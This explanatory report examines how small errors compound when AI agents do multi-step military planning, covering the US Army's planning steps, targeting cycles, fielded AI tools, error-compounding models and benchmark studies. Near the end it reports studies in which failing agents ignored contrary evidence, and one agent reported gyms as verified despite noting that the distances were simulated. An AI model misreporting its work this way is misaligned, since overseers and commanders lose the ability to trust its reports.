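# Error compounding when AI agents carry out multi-step military planning

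## What is military staff planning, and where do AI agents enter it?

Military staff planning is how a headquarters turns a mission into orders that its units can carry out. The commander makes the decisions, and the staff prepares them by gathering information, working out options, checking whether they are possible and writing down the result. In a US Army brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, the staff has separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and communications, along with specialists in artillery and engineering. These sections depend on each other's work. The supply officer cannot calculate fuel until the operations officer has chosen routes, and the operations officer cannot choose routes without an estimate of where the enemy is.

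Armies divide planning into steps because of this dependence. Each step produces documents and graphics, called staff products, and the next step starts from them. The steps also let the commander correct the staff before it has spent days on the wrong idea. But *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, reports that units short of time often omit steps, and that a decade of observation by Army trainers pointed to a significant loss of skill in detailed planning.

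Since 2025 the US military has been trying out AI agents on parts of staff planning, mainly to draft options for commanders and to sort intelligence for possible targets.

### The seven steps of the military decision-making process

The US Army's procedure is the military decision-making process (MDMP), which runs from receipt of a mission to a finished order. Field manual FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, describes it. In the table, a course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission, and a warning order is a brief advance notice that lets subordinate units start preparing.

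| Step | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Order from the higher headquarters | Planning timetable, commander's initial guidance, first warning order |
| 2. Mission analysis | Higher order, intelligence, initial guidance | Problem statement, restated mission, intelligence estimate, assumptions, risks, evaluation criteria, second warning order |
| 3. Course of action development | Restated mission, commander's intent and guidance, intelligence estimate, assumptions | Two or more courses of action, each with a sketch and a provisional allocation of units |
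| 4. Course of action analysis (war game) | Courses of action, expected enemy actions, assumptions | Refined courses of action, synchronization matrix, decision points |
| 5. Course of action comparison | Refined courses of action, war-game results, evaluation criteria | Recommended course of action |
| 6. Course of action approval | Recommendation and the comparison behind it | Approved course of action, final guidance, third warning order |
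| 7. Orders production, dissemination and transition | Approved course of action, synchronization matrix | Operation order with its annexes |

An invented example shows how the products connect. A division orders one of its brigades to seize a river crossing by 0500 on the third day, so that a second brigade can pass through and continue east. The brigade has three battalions of infantry and tanks, an artillery battalion, and an engineer company with a floating bridge. It could cross at a northern site beside a village or a southern site at a bend in the river.

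When the staff receives the mission, it collects the division's order and maps, and the commander tells it to look at a night crossing. During mission analysis, the staff goes through the order for the tasks it states and for unstated tasks the crossing requires, such as clearing mines from the near bank. It also lists the limits, including the deadline and a ban on shelling the village. The intelligence section writes in its estimate that an enemy infantry company holds the far bank and a tank company waits in reserve. The section expects the tanks to need four hours to reach either site, because it has marked the shortest road as impassable for them. The commander then approves a restated mission and gives an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result.

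The staff now develops two courses of action, one for each site, with the same timing. Infantry cross in boats at midnight, the bridge opens at 0300, and the brigade's tanks are on the far bank an hour before the enemy's can arrive at 0400. In the war game, the staff plays out each course of action in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. An intelligence officer plays the enemy and brings in the tank company at 0400, because that is the time in the estimate. The staff records the result in a synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit and function does in each time period. It also marks decision points, such as the moment by which the commander must commit the brigade's reserve.

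The staff compares the two options by scoring them against the criteria it wrote during mission analysis. It recommends the northern site, and the commander approves. The staff then writes the operation order, which consists of a base order and lettered annexes for artillery, engineers, supply and other functions, with times taken from the matrix.

The same judgment can appear in several products under different names. According to the U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk*, staffs tend to treat the parts of the MDMP as separate tasks, although the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the evaluation criteria are nearly the same thing in different formats. For the brigade, the enemy tanks are the problem to solve, the chief risk and probably the first criterion for choosing a site. An officer who finds the four-hour figure in all three places has no independent confirmation of it, because all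 three repeat the same judgment.

The intelligence estimate is unusually important in this process. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) divide intelligence preparation into four stages: evaluating the battlespace, analyzing it, assessing the enemy's capabilities and working out the enemy's likely courses of action. They argue that because friendly plans depend so heavily on the last stage, imprecise work in the earlier stages can produce maneuver plans that miss their objectives.

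In a larger headquarters, the products also pass between teams. A division has a plans cell for operations further off, a future operations cell that adapts those plans, and a current operations cell that directs the fighting under way. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, written by U.S. Army trainers about large-scale combat operations (LSCO), recommends that the plans cell take responsibility for every step of the MDMP rather than hand the work over after developing courses of action.

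### Joint and NATO planning

When several services operate together, US staffs use the Joint Planning Process, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish in JP 5-0. It too has seven steps, in almost the same order: planning initiation, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and writing the plan or order. The scale is different, because a combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region such as Europe or the Pacific, plans campaigns that can last months. It has to work out which forces to request and in what order to move them, and civilian leaders review its plans.

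NATO's joint planning works similarly, but with more political control. The North Atlantic Council, where all the allies decide by consensus, approves the concept of an operation before the military staff completes the full plan. Many members keep their national procedures for tactical planning. The British Army, for instance, organizes its estimate around seven questions, which overlap substantially with the MDMP.

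### The targeting cycles

Targeting is a separate procedure that runs alongside planning and continues after the order is issued. The joint targeting cycle in JP 3-60 has six phases: commanders set objectives and guidance; staffs develop and prioritize targets; staffs analyze which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect; the commander decides and assigns forces; those forces plan and carry out the missions; and analysts assess the results, which inform the next cycle. The Army's version in FM 3-60 has four: decide, detect, deliver, and assess.

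When a target appears without warning during the execution phase, crews and staffs work through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose at 0045 a crew flying a drone over the river sees armored vehicles moving (find). The staff establishes what they are and exactly where they are (fix), and keeps them in view (track). It then chooses a weapon, checks the rules and the risk to civilians, and obtains approval (target). The artillery fires (engage), and the drone crew checks the result (assess). These steps can take only minutes, and an error in the fix carries directly into the engagement.

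NATO's joint cycle has much the same phases but differs in who can rule out a strike. The North Atlantic Council sets political limits on what commanders may strike, and each ally can refuse to let its own forces attack a particular target.

### What an agent is

An agent here is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and reading its own earlier output. Suppose the brigade assigns its mission analysis to an agent. The agent opens the division's order, extracts the tasks, saves them in a list, queries a terrain database, and later drafts courses of action from the saved list. If it missed the mine-clearing task when it extracted the tasks, the drafts will probably omit it too. An officer using an ordinary chatbot reads each answer before using it, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work.

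Officials and vendors use the word more loosely. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* defines it broadly enough to include software that runs a scheduled search. In Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), the retired Army colonel John Herrman complains that many products sold as AI are little more than search engines that summarize their results. Herrman co-founded a company that sells agents for operational planning, so he is partly criticizing competitors, but his complaint is still a good reason to be cautious about headline numbers.

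### What is in use in late 2026

The largest usage figures are for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the platform had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, put the number of users at 1.5 million by the summer. Stanley gave two examples of what the agents do, which were searching the US legal code and answering questions about the law of armed conflict. Both are look-up work, so the number of agents is little evidence of how much they are used in planning. Google's Gemini agents, which the department announced in March for routine jobs, were to start on unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified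 Work* (2026). Detailed war plans are generally classified, so they would not be on those networks.

AI has gone furthest into operations through the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform with more than 50,000 users. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with cutting the time to synchronize targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Stanley's statement does not include error rates. Maven as a whole is not an agent, though Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's model Claude is used within it to help analyze intelligence and rank potential targets. During the same war, technical experts sat with operators at US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’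 prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

Military staffs have gained access to AI much faster than they have changed how they work. Canter (2026) wrote in September, in *Automating the Action Officer*, that the typical Pentagon staff officer still did essentially the same job as a predecessor in 1956, making charts, writing papers, giving briefings and coordinating between offices.

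The tools that come closest to actual planning are newer, and most of the public evidence about them concerns development and testing. The most ambitious is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on June 25, 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. MeriTalk lists operational planning among its intended uses. Officials state in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously, and they promise rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. An intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. In November the office that leads the project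 became the Super Intelligence Office; existing programs continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). European Command has a related project to bring agents into the work of a whole combatant command. Stanley described that project in May as still in development.

Thunderforge is the project most directly about planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would combine Scale's agents with Anduril's Lattice software and a Microsoft language model, and would go first to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Scale AI now advertises a 36% cut in planning time, but the source, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, is a sponsored page, not an evaluation.

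The Army's own experimental system, COA-GPT, generates and compares courses of action, and planners can direct its agents by drawing on a shared map. Soldiers tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory calls it a testbed and says it will be refined next. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, used the same system as a case study and was concerned that commanders might trust its numbers too much. Gallitelli cites the body count in Vietnam as a precedent. Units inflated enemy losses to please their superiors, and the Pentagon used the inflated figures to measure progress. Staff colleges have also tried language models in planning exercises. Park and colleagues note that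 it is hard for outsiders to judge how mature any of these systems are because militaries publish so few technical details.

### The question of the small error

Errors get through military procedures even when no AI is involved. Herrman describes a rocket artillery battalion that had been firing against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria for weeks in 2017, apparently with success. When the unit began to assess every strike, it found that rockets from one area were landing five to ten meters off, which in a city can mean hitting the wrong building. Nobody had complained. By default, the fire-control software measured target elevation from a different reference surface than the launchers used.

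The plan for the brigade at the river could contain the same kind of error. If the road that the intelligence section marked as impassable can carry tanks, the enemy reserve needs two and a half hours instead of four and arrives at 0230, half an hour before the bridge opens. By then, the wrong mark on the map has affected the intelligence estimate, both courses of action, the war game, the synchronization matrix and the annexes, which may all be consistent with one another. If agents write some or all of these products, what happens to a small error when many later products depend on it?

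## How do small error rates multiply over many steps?

Suppose the brigade's plan rests on 100 separate judgments, such as whether a road can carry tanks or how long the bridge takes to build. If an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%.

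### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n necessary steps, the agent does each one correctly with probability p independently of the others, and nobody corrects errors. The chance of complete success is then pⁿ. Engineers use the same formula for a machine that stops when any one of its parts breaks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this formula as a baseline and point out that when p = 0.99, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

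Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln s / ln p

| Per-step accuracy | Chance that 100 steps are all correct | Step at which success falls below 50% | Step at which success falls below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
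| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 3 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 106 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,932 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the task length an agent can reach at a given success rate is inversely proportional to its error rate. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the reachable task ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single questions. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of achievable tasks still grows quickly. A headquarters, however, would hardly accept a plan with an even chance of containing an error. As the last column shows, an agent with 99% accuracy can do only ten steps before its success rate drops below 90%.

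The derivation assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that one error ends the attempt. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and they found in experiments that accuracy can fall once a model's earlier errors are in its context.

### The half-life form

It is hard to say how many steps an intelligence estimate contains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task in the time a human needs for it. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the probability of a first failure in the next minute of work, given none so far, is the same in every minute. Each agent then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

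S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50% at one half-life becomes 25% at two and about 6% at four. The success rate for an hour's work is the same whether one counts it as a single task or as six ten-minute tasks.

Setting S(t) equal to another success rate gives the horizon for that rate. For 80%, t/h is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 1.4% of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. Raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by about ten.

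This model roughly fits early data on software and research tasks, which Ord took as indirect evidence for two possible causes: long tasks may consist of many subtasks that an agent has to get right one after another, and agents may recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

### Steps and tasks of unequal difficulty

Staff work mixes hard judgments with routine copying. Suppose that 90 of the 100 steps are easy, with an accuracy of 99.9%, and ten are hard, with an accuracy of 90.9%. Average accuracy is still 99%, but the chance of success drops slightly, from 37% to 35%, because for a given average a product is largest when all its factors are equal. The uneven split matters much more for deciding which steps to improve. Perfect accuracy on the easy steps would raise the chance of success only to 39%, while 99% accuracy on the ten hard ones would raise it to 83%.

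Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply a similar idea to the tokens, or word fragments, that a language model writes one at a time. They are answering the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that such models are doomed on long outputs because (1 − e)ⁿ goes to zero for any constant error rate e. In their view only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and the rest get easier as context accumulates. With k key tokens among n,

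P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the others. If e_non is close to zero, nearly everything depends on how k grows. If it grows with the square root of n, an output four times as long has only twice as many key tokens. If it stops growing at some point, extra length adds almost no risk.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on one benchmark, and tokens are not planning steps. The idea is plausible up to a point for the river crossing. Another twenty pages of annexes would add few judgments as important as the estimate of when the enemy tanks will arrive, but a second crossing, with its own roads, enemy and timetable, would add a new set of them.

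Differences in task difficulty can also make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. Across all tasks, 29% of runs fail in the first hour. By the end of the eighth hour, nearly all the runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are almost all on the easier tasks. Fewer than 9% of the survivors fail in the next hour, even though the hazard rate within each task has stayed the same.

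Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaced the constant hazard rate with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^b), where a sets the time scale and b the shape. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard rate, and the values for agents clustered around 0.6, which suggests a falling one. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazard rates can produce exactly such a curve, as can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates.

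### Errors that occur together

An agent that misunderstands the commander's intent will probably go wrong in several places, so its errors are not independent. Suppose this happens in one run in ten and cuts per-step accuracy to 91%, compared with 99.89% in the other runs. Average accuracy is again 99%, and a 100-step run still contains one error on average. But 81% of runs have no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent, because most errors occur in the bad runs, which average about nine each.

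Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, proved that if steps are associated, the chance that they all succeed is at least the product of their separate chances. Random variables are associated if any two non-decreasing functions of them have a covariance of zero or more. For steps that either succeed or fail, this means roughly that they tend to succeed or fail together. So if p is an agent's average accuracy over all runs, pⁿ is a lower bound on its chance of getting all n steps right when errors are positively dependent.

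The same dependence weakens checking. In *Lecture 12*, Huseby and Dahl give the matching result for a system that needs only one working component. If its components are associated, the system is at most as reliable as it would be if they were independent. Two reviewers who each overlook 10% of errors would together overlook 1% if they were independent. If they tend to overlook the same errors, the figure could be as high as 10%. Such overlap is a real possibility when one model both writes and reviews a product, or when several headquarters use the same model.

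Human reliability analysis already adjusts for dependence between successive actions. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a technique that grades this dependence on five levels, from zero to complete, each with its own equation for the chance of a further error.

### Work that can recover

So far a single error has been final, but staffs do find and fix mistakes. A simple way to include this is to treat the work as being in one of two states, clean or contaminated by an error. At each step clean work becomes contaminated with probability q, and contaminated work becomes clean again with probability r. If c is the chance that the work is clean after one step, the chance after the next step is

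(1 − q)c + r(1 − c)

If r = 0, this reduces to the basic formula, and the chance of clean work shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. If r is positive, that chance levels off at r / (q + r). An agent that is at least as likely to recover from an error as to make one would never fall below 50%, so it would have no 50% horizon.

Wang and colleagues use three states in an appendix. The third is irreversible failure, which contaminated work enters with probability b at each step. The brigade might enter this state by committing its infantry to a crossing that the enemy tanks will reach first. Setting b to zero gives the two-state model. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, q = 0.03 and, in the last column, b = 0.05.

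| Recovery probability r | Clean after 100 steps, b = 0 | Clean after 1,000 steps, b = 0 | Clean after 100 steps, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 63% | 63% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 77% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 89% | 58% |

Even a 5% chance of recovery at each step makes a large difference when errors stay reversible. If errors can become irreversible, much of that gain is lost and the chance of clean work again decays exponentially. With a recovery chance of r = 0.25 per step and a chance of irreversible harm of b = 0.05 per step while an error remains unfixed, the chance of clean work after 1,000 steps is below 1%. The long-run hazard rate is roughly q × b / (r + b), which is the chance of an error multiplied by the chance that it does irreversible harm before anyone fixes it. In this example the hazard rate is about 0.005 per step, a sixth of the rate at which errors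 occur. Reviews and rehearsals can lower it by raising r, provided they happen before the harm becomes irreversible.

The model is optimistic in keeping r constant, because an error gets harder to remove as it spreads. If a road is classified wrongly only on the map, one correction fixes it. Once the error has reached the synchronization matrix and several annexes, correcting the map alone leaves those documents wrong.

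Retrying can also go badly. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that has to complete a chain of tool calls. If any call fails, the agent restarts with the failed attempt still in its context, which raises the error rate. With 20 calls and an error rate per call of 2% on the first attempt and 5% on the second, the agent succeeds within two attempts 79% of the time. If it cleared its context before the second attempt and kept the 2% rate, it would succeed 89% of the time.

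### How data could tell the models apart

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another model, which doesn't divide a task into steps. It treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h / (h + t). The next table compares this model with the two hazard-rate models.

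| Model | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | 80% horizon as share of 50% horizon | 99% horizon as share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 25% | 6% | 32% | 1.4% |
| Falling hazard rate (Weibull, shape 0.6) | 35% | 20% | 15% | 0.09% |
| Length as difficulty | 33% | 20% | 25% | 1.0% |

The two-state recovery model instead predicts a success rate that levels off as tasks get longer. Results on long tasks could therefore distinguish a constant hazard rate from the alternatives fairly easily. They would hardly distinguish the last two rows from each other, because these nearly agree on long tasks but differ more than tenfold in the 99% horizon. For the agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon would be six minutes in one row and half a minute in the other. Ord considers horizons at this level deeply uncertain for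 the same reason.

Running each task more than once would help test whether the hazard rate is constant within a task. If it is, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally demanding two-hour task. Zhao shows that the chance of succeeding twice at a task of one length should then equal the ordinary success rate at twice that length, even if tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. A lower chance of two successes would suggest that the hazard rate falls during a task, and a higher chance would suggest that it rises.

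This test still assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as the same work set as a separate one-hour task. To check this, evaluators have to record whether the work is correct at a fixed point partway through. Zhao did so with chains of simple arithmetic on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A follow-up traced most of this drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Orders for larger operations also tend to be longer, so planning agents could have a similar problem, although arithmetic chains cannot show how large it would be.

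Agents' ability to recover from errors is easy to mismeasure. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of various sizes on chains of tool calls, first supplying a correct history at each step and then letting the models continue from their own output. On six-step chains, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B was 57% with a correct history and 18% with its own. Across all the models, none of 580 steps that followed an error was scored as correct. But the scoring accepted only values on one fixed path of answers, and a model that had left the path had no information from which to work out those values, so even an agent that often recovered would have scored zero.

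Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same output, counting a step as correct if it followed from the model's own current value, even if that value was wrong. Under that rule, earlier errors reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for a second model, with wide margins of uncertainty. An evaluation that compared an agent's staff products with a single approved solution could have the same flaw, because an agent that corrects an early error may produce a different but workable plan.

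## Do real agents fail the way multiplication predicts?

Multiplication predicts real agents' failures only on some tasks. In experiments from 2026, agents' success fell faster than pⁿ predicts on some long tasks and much more slowly on others. Whether it fell faster or more slowly than predicted depended largely on whether the agent could see its errors, whether it could undo them, and how much of the work the evaluators graded.

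### Predicted and observed success

The formula predicts an agent's success rate on a long task by raising its success rate on short tasks to the power of the number of short tasks that make up the long one. Four studies report the numbers needed to compare this prediction with agents' actual success rates.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gave twelve models puzzles that required turning one arrangement of items into another through a series of permitted moves. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task. In the kind most like agent work, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and must inspect each link with a tool to learn where it leads. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in a total of 23,392 runs. It sorted the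 tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models send requests to simulated web services, first in single subtasks and then in chains of up to 20 subtasks.

| Model and task | Success on shorter task | Longer task | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, puzzles | 78% at 10 moves | 30 moves | 47% | 34% |
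| Qwen2.5-72B, hidden chain | 87% at 8 links | 16 links | 76% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B, mixed tasks | 76% on tasks under 5 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours, counted as four times as long | 33% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3, mixed tasks | 93% on tasks under 5 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours, counted as four times as long | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, web services | 94.9% on one subtask | 20 linked subtasks | 35% | 72.7% |

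### Tasks on which success fell faster

The puzzles are the clearest case of fast decay. GPT-4o solved fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50 moves, although a constant accuracy per move would predict up to 29%. Guo and colleagues think the error rate rises during a run because the model has to work out the current arrangement from an ever longer text. In their fitted model, each further move adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate. But puzzles that need more moves are also harder to search, so length may not explain the whole drop. The models solved 76–94% of the puzzles when they could hand the calculation to a program, and 17–42% when they reasoned in text alone.

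On Mittal's hidden chains, seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. The individual figures are noisy. Each seems to come from about 15 trials, and one small model did better at sixteen links than at four. Most of the models date from 2024.

Across all four kinds of task, Mittal found that a constant accuracy per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average per-step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but that does not necessarily follow. One task was to keep several account balances up to date. An agent that gets a balance wrong will usually go on reporting wrong balances, so its accuracy will fall over the run even if the chance of a first error never changes. Mittal's projections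 for longer tasks are not usable, because they put success over eight steps at 42%, while the 61% average per-step accuracy they start from gives 2%.

Zhao's arithmetic experiments are better evidence that length itself increases errors, because the same steps went wrong more often in a longer task. With Qwen3-8B, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Zhao repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer. It got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

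When errors tend to occur together, pⁿ is a lower bound on the chance of completing all n steps without error, but only if p is the accuracy on those steps within the long task. Evaluators usually measure p on short tasks. If the steps get harder within a long task, the actual success rate can fall below the bound calculated from short-task accuracy.

### Tasks on which success fell more slowly

Khanal and colleagues' results mostly contradict their conclusion that agents generally decay faster than multiplication predicts. They base that conclusion on two weaker models, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo, but their rule can be applied to all ten models they tested. For long tasks, the rule raises the short-task success rate to the fourth power, and eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, score above the prediction. For medium tasks, it squares the short-task rate, and six of the ten score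 below the prediction.

Counting a long task as only four short ones also sets the predicted success rate too high, so agents can easily fall short of it. The longest tasks took people at least two hours and the shortest at most five minutes, a ratio of at least 24. If the risk of failure were the same for each minute of human work, DeepSeek V3 would complete about 17% of the longest tasks, but it completed 80%.

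Human working time is a poor measure of what an agent has to do, though. Some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed subtasks. By that measure, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The hours a staff officer spends on a task may therefore be a poor guide to how error-prone it is for an agent, especially when most of those hours go into reading.

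Wan and colleagues found the largest gap in favor of the agents. GPT-5.5 completed single subtasks 94.9% of the time, so multiplication predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. The chains came from only eleven simulated environments, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but even its lower end is above the prediction. Across all 19 models, the formula predicted an average of 41.4% and the models achieved 74.4%, excluding two environments in which no model completed the full chain.

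Much of this gap may come from grading. To pass a chain, an agent had to get the last subtask right, along with any earlier results that the grader treated as essential to it. The designers put few links between subtasks, so an agent could often skip earlier ones. In successful runs on the 20-subtask chains, agents made a median of 14 tool calls, less than one per subtask. If a typical chain required only six subtasks, independent errors at GPT-5.5's rate would give 73% success, almost exactly the observed figure. Nobody has counted how many subtasks each chain required, so this calculation shows only that grading could explain the result.

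The two environments that every model failed were the ones where the grader checked intermediate steps most strictly, which supports the same suspicion. But the instructions did not mention some of the steps it checked, so the failures may be due more to the instructions than to the agents.

Wan and colleagues suggest that a second cause is correlated success across subtasks. An agent that handles the early part of an environment well tends to handle the rest well too, so failures concentrate in some runs and environments instead of spreading evenly. Separating this effect from that of grading would require regrading every intermediate step.

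### How an agent's own errors affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model becomes less accurate after seeing its own mistakes. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up the number assigned to it, and added that number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

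The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but lost accuracy when some were wrong. Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched on was the exception, staying equally accurate even when all its earlier answers were wrong.

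Reasoning does not protect models on every task. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with a failed attempt at the problem already in the prompt. Their accuracy dropped, though less in the strongest models, and new solutions resembled the failed one. Labeling the attempt as wrong did not fix this. Reasoning may protect models less here than it does with a running total because a failed attempt gives them a complete line of argument to follow rather than just a number. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models also tended to repeat wrong answers from earlier in a conversation, and did so more as the number of wrong turns grew. An agent asked to revise a course of action the commander has just rejected is in a similar position, because the rejected draft is usually still in its context.

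The evidence is mixed on whether deleting old material from the context helps. In the running-total task, models did much better when they saw only the most recent turns, since the last total contains everything needed for the next step. But Mittal found that shortening the history made success fall more steeply, even though the agents carried the current state forward. Telling models to recheck their totals at every turn helped some of them at first, but the extra text filled up their context sooner.

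The effect's frequency is harder to estimate in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in a text-based household game. They acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

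For a given average accuracy, clustered errors make an error-free run more likely, although Khanal and colleagues attribute fast decay to errors that occur together. Guo and colleagues found that an error at one step raises the chance of an error at the next. This adds errors to runs that have already gone wrong, but it doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors. The formula for an error-free plan should therefore use the error rate before the first mistake. If the staff can tolerate and repair a few mistakes, the error rate after the first one matters too.

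### What happened in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, with some programming. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that led to the failure and what happened to it afterward. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Most of these errors were either wrong decisions made with adequate information or facts and results that an agent had invented.

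In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 32 of those, that evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

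Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or a checking tool flagged an error in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. Going back to a saved copy of the agent's earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error after going back.

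A language model, Claude, annotated the runs in this study, with a separate instance for each run. The study does not report how well human annotators would agree with Claude. The only comparison is with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of them. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the labels answer a slightly different question, but the exact percentages still deserve little weight.

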